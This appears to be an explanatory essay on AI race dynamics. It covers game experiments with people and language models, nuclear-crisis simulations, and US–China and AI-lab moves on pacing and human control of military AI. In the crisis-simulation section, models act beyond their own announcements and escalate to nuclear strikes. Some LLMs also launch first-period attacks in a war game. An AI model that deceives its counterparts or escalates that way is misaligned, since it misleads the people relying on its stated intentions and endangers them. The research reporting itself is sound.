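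When the researchers then looked for other patterns, the clearest was that players copied each other. An unsafe choice by the opponent more than doubled the odds that a player would choose unsafely in the next round. The evidence is weaker for the effect in the study's title, that players who are behind take more risks. In the fullest analysis, when both players had just chosen safely, each step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this result only narrowly passed the usual test of significance. After a player's own unsafe choice, being ahead went with slightly more risk-taking. Falling behind may well push people towards risk, but a new experiment would need to test that hypothesis.

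Fernández Domingos and Han suggest that policy should reduce competitive pressure as well as individual risk. Their experiment cannot show that this would work, because the pressure was the same in every treatment. The game also leaves out the shared danger in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because a setback ruins only the company that suffers it.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game against copies of themselves. Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56 percent of the time. Among seven models, the rate ranged from 17 percent for OpenAI's small GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The rate was 22 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 33 percent for its Claude Opus 5.

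OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano, at 54 percent, came close to the human average, but players with similar averages can play differently. Pham and colleagues sorted the games into 11 common patterns. People's games included all 11, while the two Claude models almost always followed one of two, both of which began with safe choices on each side. Claude Opus 5 chose the unsafe option in nearly every round when the cap was 10 percent and hardly ever when it was 90 percent, a much sharper response to the risk than people showed.

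The models also responded strongly to instructions. Describing the company's chief as willing to take risks rather than cautious raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The wording of an AI agent's instructions could therefore matter more than its incentives when it negotiates or plans on someone's behalf.

A model can also make a legal move without understanding how that move changes the game. Pham and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with 685 questions and answers. The model recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. The larger models may have tracked the race much better, but their choices alone do not prove it.

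### War and peace between language models

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, used a simpler game to study war. In each period, two copies of a model each choose whether to attack or do nothing, and the game ends as soon as either attacks. From best to worst, the outcomes for each player are attacking alone, mutual peace, mutual attack, and being attacked while doing nothing. Chupilkin calls this a security dilemma, in which one side's efforts to protect itself threaten the other. The outcomes are ranked as in a prisoner's dilemma, but the players have some reason to keep the peace because they don't know how many periods there will be.

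Four models played 320 games, 80 in each version:

| Version | Games ending in war |
|---|---|
| Two players, unknown end | 65% |
| Three players | 81.3% |
| Known end after 10 periods | 100% |
| Public messages | 42.5% |

A third player raised the probability of war by 16.3 percentage points. This is partly because three players offer more chances for someone to attack. If each copy had attacked independently and as often as it did with one rival, the rate of war would have risen to about 71 percent. Much of the remaining increase came from Anthropic's Sonnet, which never went to war in two-player games but did in 30 percent of its three-player games. This supports the worry that restraint is harder to sustain among several AI companies than between two, though only for these models and this game.

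When both players know which period is the last, neither has a reason to cooperate in it, because no future cooperation is at stake. Both can foresee this, so they have no reason to cooperate in the period before it either, and so on back to the start. Some of the models wrote out this argument, and 60 of the 80 games ended in the first period. Rivals in an AI race may reason similarly if they expect one company or country to win decisively soon, even though the race has no end date that everyone knows.

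When models could send messages, 34 wars broke out, and 33 of them began in the first period, before either side had read anything from the other. Without messages, 51 wars began in the first period. The models must therefore have become more peaceful because the instructions mentioned a public channel, not because of anything a rival wrote. Nearly every pair that avoided war in the first period stayed at peace, with or without messages. Some models in Chupilkin's logs proposed rules, such as announcing an attack one period in advance, but the war rates do not show that such promises worked.

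### Threats in simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes a more elaborate test of Schelling's theory of threats. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. Every turn, each model announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Random accidents sometimes made an action more extreme than the model had chosen, and only that model knew it was an accident.

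Threats seldom made opponents comply. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of the 268 nuclear-level actions, which included threats and alerts as well as strikes. The few successes came from players who had already shown they would follow through. No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something, even when it was losing.

Some of this fits Schelling's account of credibility, since past action made threats more believable in these games than words or a large arsenal did. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 percent of the time at low levels of conflict, but in the middle range of the escalation ladder it went further than it had announced 70 percent of the time. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 earned a reputation for restraint that its rivals exploited, and it lost all four against other models. With a deadline, it escalated much further and won six of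 eight games.

Payne also claims that high mutual credibility sped up conflict instead of preventing it, but the evidence is three games with conflicting results, which cannot establish the claim. In each game, a model played against itself. Two copies of Claude, which found each other credible, reached the nuclear level on turn 4 and finished on turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other highly credible, but they played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Two copies of Gemini did not trust each other, yet they reached the nuclear level earliest of the three pairs.

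The simulation is also only a partial test of Schelling's argument. Every game had a winner, even when it ended in nuclear strikes, so a model could treat nuclear war as a way to win. That weakens the shared fear of disaster on which the argument depends. The players also could not make a binding promise that compliance would end the danger. The results are a warning about using language models as crisis advisers, especially since GPT-5.2 looked restrained until it faced a deadline. They are much weaker evidence that human leaders would ignore nuclear threats.

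### Schelling diagrams and learning agents

Researchers in cooperative AI, which studies how AI systems can work with each other and with people, use mixed-motive games to find out when agents learn to cooperate. With more than two players, a payoff table soon becomes unwieldy. A Schelling diagram instead plots a player's payoff against the number of others who cooperate, with one line for cooperating and another for defecting.

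Cleanup is a good example of a mixed-motive game from multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several programs learn in the same world by trial and error from rewards. Five agents earn rewards by picking apples, which grow only if somebody cleans a nearby river, and an agent cannot pick while it is cleaning. Suppose, for simplicity, that each cleaner adds 2 apples to everyone's harvest and gives up 3 of its own. If n others clean, an agent gets 2n apples if it only picks and 2n − 1 if it cleans too.

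The diagram then has two parallel rising lines, with defection always 1 apple higher. Everyone gets 0 apples if nobody cleans and 7 if all five clean, so this is a five-player prisoner's dilemma. If the lines crossed and cooperation yielded more once enough others cooperated, the game would be a stag hunt. If cooperation yielded more only when few others cooperated, it would resemble chicken. The same diagram could show what an AI company gains from pacing as more of its competitors do so.

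In the game Cleanup, learning agents cooperate by cleaning a river, which takes many small moves rather than a single choice. Researchers therefore train some agents to cooperate and others to defect, mix them in different numbers and plot the average rewards. Edward Hughes and colleagues at DeepMind did this in 2018. Agents that pursued only their own rewards failed to keep the river clean. Groups did better when some agents lost reward for earning more than the others. This solution relies on a designer changing its own agents' payoffs, and a government cannot simply change a rival's.

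The Concordia contest tested whether language-model agents could cooperate with new partners and in new situations. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) describe the results in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*. Twenty-five teams wrote agents for five kinds of situation, including haggling over prices, a strike, and an alliance between two villages against raiders. In some tests, most of the players were copies of a team's agent, which showed whether they could keep cooperating with a few outsiders present. In others, the agent was in the minority and had to adapt to the group.

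The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 (the lowest possible) to 1 (the highest). Only five agents did significantly better than a simple baseline agent. The agents had the most trouble when they had to persuade others, follow conventions or discourage antisocial behaviour. Skill at persuasion was the main difference between the best agents and the baseline.

All the agents ran on Gemma 2 9B, a model that was small even in 2024, when the contest took place, so the score is weak evidence of what frontier models can do now. Several teams also reported much higher scores in the practice scenarios than in the final ones. Their agents may have adapted too closely to the practice scenarios. If so, cooperation in a familiar test is a poor predictor of how an agent will treat a stranger.

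## What governments and labs have done

The stakes are far higher for governments and AI companies than in the experiments with people and language models, so their conduct is more direct evidence about AI rivalry. It is also harder to interpret, because nobody varied one condition while holding the others fixed, and nobody can see what a company that slowed down would have done if its rivals had behaved differently. Leaders' public explanations are weak evidence, because a leader who planned to race would also praise safety. An action is better evidence if an insincere leader would have been unwilling to make the sacrifices it required.

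### Four kinds of costly signal

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report on AI by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, distinguishes four kinds of costly signal, which differ in when the sender incurs the cost. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University published it.

| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | An example from AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Tied hands** | Later, if it breaks its word | A president promises in public that humans will control nuclear launches |
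| **Sunk costs** | At the start, with no way to recover the money | A government builds a large centre for testing AI systems |
| **Instalment costs** | Repeatedly, for as long as the commitment lasts | A company accounts to inspectors every year for its use of AI chips |
| **Reducible costs** | At the start, but later benefits can offset the cost | A developer invests in models that people can interpret, which may prove more reliable |

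A promise that ties the sender's hands is credible only to the extent that an audience would punish the sender for breaking it. Sunk costs show that the sender cared when it incurred them, but they give it no reason to continue. Instalment costs are better evidence of present intentions, since the sender can stop incurring them at any time.

Imbrie and colleagues gave Anthropic's delay in releasing its chatbot Claude as one example of a costly signal. Anthropic held Claude back until after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and they counted the lost business as an instalment cost. (Toner, a co-author, sat on OpenAI's board when the report came out.) But few outsiders knew about Anthropic's decision at the time, so it can't have done much to reassure rivals.

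### Human control of weapons

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments only reported this in their summaries of the meeting, though *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (Werbach, 2025) calls it a signed agreement.

The rule that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons is a good candidate for a focal point, because it is as simple as "no gas" and favours neither country. Agreeing to it also required little sacrifice. The United States had already said in its 2022 nuclear policy review that it would keep a human involved in these decisions, and no leader wants to lose control of their own arsenal. A government therefore has reason to follow the rule even if its rival does not, so the pledge is poor evidence of how either would behave if tempted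 to cheat.

Donald Trump and Xi appear to have extended the idea when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports an interview the next day in which the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described the understanding in two ways. In one, humans must take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and in the other, they must take part before any major operation begins. The broader version might rule out automatic defences that shoot down incoming missiles, while the narrower one might let AI choose every target once a general had approved the attack.

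The account from China's state news agency is different again. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI risks and for AI to remain under human control, but it does not mention military decisions. According to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *特朗普表示与习近平主席就制定人工智能领域的共同安全措施达成一致* (2026), Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed to set AI safety rules together.

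None of these accounts contradicts Bessent's. But if Beijing has not publicly confirmed the military rule, it has not bound itself, because few people could accuse it of breaking the promise. Both governments reported the nuclear pledge in 2024. The 2026 understanding is broader but less well documented.

In September, the White House said that Trump and Xi had agreed to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The Chinese foreign ministry said that it respected the American wording and that the parties could discuss the matter and seek consensus, but it did not say that China had agreed (Zhao, *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问*, 2026). This smaller episode is another reason for caution, because the US government may sometimes report an agreement when the Chinese government thinks it was only being polite.

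The leaders were able to put other security principles in writing at Shenzhen. On the same day, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration repeating Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev's 1985 statement against nuclear war. The summary of its other commitments in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) lists United Nations reform, more refined fuel and less interference from international courts, but not AI.

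Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. Human involvement could mean studying the evidence for an hour or approving a list of targets in ten seconds. A foreign inspector could not easily check compliance, because an army could put a human in charge of its drones during an inspection and change the software afterwards. Cheating would also be more tempting than with nuclear launches, because an army that lets its machines act alone may be faster than one that waits for people.

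### Limits on capability and computing power

The Global Call for AI Red Lines went much further than the two governments have. More than 200 prominent people signed it in September 2025, asking governments to agree by the end of 2026 on international limits with strong enforcement. Its suggestions included keeping AI out of nuclear command, banning lethal autonomous weapons, and banning systems that can copy themselves without human permission. The Shenzhen understanding overlaps with the suggestions about weapons, but neither government's account of the meeting mentions limits on what AI systems can do or how much computing power developers can use.

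One reason is that such limits would require the two countries to give up something valuable. Werbach notes that AI systems that can find new ways to break into computers, or persuade people to become spies, are threatening in a rival's hands but useful to one's own military and intelligence services. He doubts that either country would give them up.

Limits on capability also make poor bright lines. To enforce a ban on self-copying systems, inspectors would need a test that both sides accepted, and a model that failed to copy itself in the test might succeed with better tools. Limits on computing power are clearer because they are numbers, and large data centres are hard to hide. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump later revoked, required companies to report training runs that used more than 10^26 calculations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model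 poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25. These thresholds trigger duties rather than cap computing power, but they suggest that powers of ten are natural places to draw a line.

A fixed cap loosens over time as better algorithms get more out of the same computing power. The rivals would also have to choose between an equal and a proportional cap, and similar disputes hampered players in the bargaining experiments. For now, the two governments do not agree that they want limits. Trump warned at Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The headline of The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) describes a similar split at their September meeting in Washington.

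### An incident channel and new chip restrictions

The September summit produced an agreement, announced by both governments, to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications, CBS News reported. The summit also launched a bilateral dialogue on AI but left the competition over technology unresolved, according to ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026).

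In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing argues that a channel could help because a malfunctioning AI system may look like a deliberate attack, and AI-enabled systems act so fast that officials have little time to tell the difference. This is close to Schelling's false-alarm problem. The channel counts as arms control in his broad sense, since it could make war less likely without reducing either side's power.

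A channel for governments to report AI incidents to each other is easy to set up, and a government that had launched an attack could use it to claim an accident. A message will be believable only if the sender supplies evidence, such as records of what the AI system did, and has been honest about earlier incidents. Regularly reporting embarrassing failures would be an instalment cost, meaning one the sender keeps bearing over time, and a much stronger signal than agreeing to open the channel.

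While these talks continued, both governments tightened their controls on technology. On 16 October, China published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but not access through websites or apps, and it exempts technology already public through open-source releases. China's commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power.

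In the months before their May summit, the United States eased controls on some chips, including Nvidia's H200, and China suspended its export controls on rare earths and critical minerals until November 2026, according to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. These steps resemble the small instalments that Schelling recommended to people who distrust each other, because each government could stop if the other did. But the steps were about trade, and neither government made them conditional on AI safety.

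The chip restrictions cost American companies sales for as long as they last, so they are also a costly signal, but of a determination to compete. By Imbrie and colleagues' test, this was Washington's most credible message that week. It is compatible with a mixed-motive game, but the American government has so far given up more to compete than to cooperate.

### Distrust and the price of a deal

Each government can point to the other's conduct as a reason to keep racing. Bessent argued that American labs needed to stay ahead because a technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. The Trump administration subtitled its AI Action Plan "Winning the Race", and Werbach explains that this reflects a belief that the race has a winner.

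On the day of the chip restrictions, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, about an AI declaration by the United States and nine other countries. She replied that countries should not draw ideological lines or form closed, exclusive groups, according to Yicai's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理 不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026). Xiao worries that talk of a race leads officials to mistake a rival's precautions for offensive moves.

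Xiao proposes separating the governance of risks from the competition over capabilities. Bessent makes a similar separation when he says that human involvement in military operations has "nothing to do with competition". This can work for an incident channel but not for pacing, which limits the capabilities the two countries are competing over.

Another proposal is for the United States to ease its chip restrictions in return for limits on the pace of AI development that both sides can verify. In Schelling's terms, the restrictions are useful as pressure only if the United States can credibly promise to ease them if China accepts the limits. Chinese officials who hear Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent say that America must stay ahead may conclude that the restrictions will remain whatever they do.

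The offer may also be worth less than it seems. Bessent said, according to AsiaOne, that China had ordered few H200s, the most advanced chips it could buy under licence, while it tried to develop its own. He thought China was probably many years behind. Even so, a country that is not buying the chips it can get will not concede much for more of them, though it might for better ones. Delivered chips are also hard to take back, whereas China could abandon a pacing promise later. Delivering them in small batches after successful inspections would reduce that risk but not remove it.

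### The labs' essays and delays

AI companies have also begun to discuss restraint and, in a few cases, to practise it. Employees of AI companies issued a public statement in July 2026. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on pacing, and OpenAI delayed training. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the main stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. He said the company wanted to improve security and alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend) and that no incident had prompted the decision.

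He also announced that Anthropic would pause the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research to make AI more capable.

| Action | Cost | Reversibility | What rivals can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Employee statement** | Possible harm to signatories' careers | Binds no company | The statement |
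| **Amodei's September essay** | Reputation, if Anthropic acts differently | Anthropic can change course at any time | The argument, but not internal plans |
| **OpenAI's training delay** | Development time | Training can resume, but the time is gone | Only what OpenAI discloses |
| **Anthropic's training delay** | At least six weeks before pretraining | Training can resume, but the time is gone | The announcement, but not the original schedule |
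| **Anthropic's release pause** | Lost sales of new models | Anthropic can end it at any time | Whether a new model is on general sale |
| **Anthropic's 14-day wait** | Some research time for each model | Anthropic can end it at any time | Very little |

The release pause is probably the best signal of the six. It costs money for as long as it lasts, and rivals and customers would notice if it ended. But Anthropic can still build stronger models and use them internally during the pause, and Fudenberg and Koh's work suggests that such hidden capabilities can make pacing collapse.

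The training delays are harder to assess, because outsiders don't know when training would otherwise have begun. A lab gives up nothing by announcing a delay if the project was already late. Chips set aside for pretraining can also do other useful work, and Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues.

Rivals who endorse pacing in response to an essay have not given anything up either. OpenAI's delay is better evidence of its intentions than a statement of support would be, but the timing doesn't show whether OpenAI was responding to Amodei, responding to the employees, or acting for reasons of its own.

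*Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, estimates that Anthropic's training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about 5 to 7 percent of six weeks. The estimate depends on the forecasters' assumptions, but a small effect is plausible because other companies can keep going and much of Anthropic's own research continues.

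The estimate shows that a delay by one company does little for safety unless it gives the company time to fix something important or persuades others to slow down. It does not show that the delay was insincere, since a company might lose six weeks to its competitors while the world gains three days. Restraint is difficult in a mixed-motive game because the company bears most of the loss while everyone shares the benefit.

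### Rival explanations

A shared interest in avoiding disaster would explain the labs' conduct. If the labs are in a stag hunt, a company may slow down to show that it is willing to cooperate, then see whether others follow. One would expect it to slow further if they did, and to welcome inspectors who could confirm the slowdown.

A company that only wanted good publicity would choose steps that attracted attention and changed little. The estimate of 2 to 3 days is consistent with that motive, but equally consistent with a sincere company that cannot slow the whole industry by itself. Publicity explains the release pause less convincingly, because the pause holds back products that customers would pay for. However, a company without enough chips to serve a new model would lose less by waiting.

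Established companies may also benefit from regulation that newcomers cannot afford, and a reputation for restraint could help them shape it. But a company that feared a race would also want binding rules, so that it would not be the only one to slow down. The details of the rules a company supports would therefore reveal more about its motives than its support for regulation alone. Expensive licences for every developer would favour incumbents, while strict limits on only the largest training runs would mainly restrict them.

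Ordinary security needs may be the simplest explanation. A more capable model is more attractive to thieves and can do more damage if it misbehaves, so a company might postpone training to improve its defences even if it had no competitors. Amodei's stated reasons are consistent with this, but also with pacing, which is supposed to give companies time to work on security and alignment.

The governments' conduct is just as ambiguous. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) cites George Chen of the Asia Group, a consultancy, who said the two sides might start with farm trade because it was relatively easy and could build trust. He thought AI was much harder. But a loosely worded pledge about human control may be easy to agree on, even within AI, and two leaders who wanted a successful summit could have made it without much fear of a shared disaster.

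These motives can also operate together. Amodei could fear a catastrophe, want better security and enjoy the good press, and a single delay would not show how much each mattered. The cases are few and recent, and they are not independent, because the companies watch each other and face the same government and public. The record also leaves out companies that slowed down without telling anyone, or that considered a delay and decided against it. Better evidence would come from harder tests, such as whether Anthropic kept its release pause while a rival took its customers, or whether a company let outside evaluators publish findings that embarrassed it.
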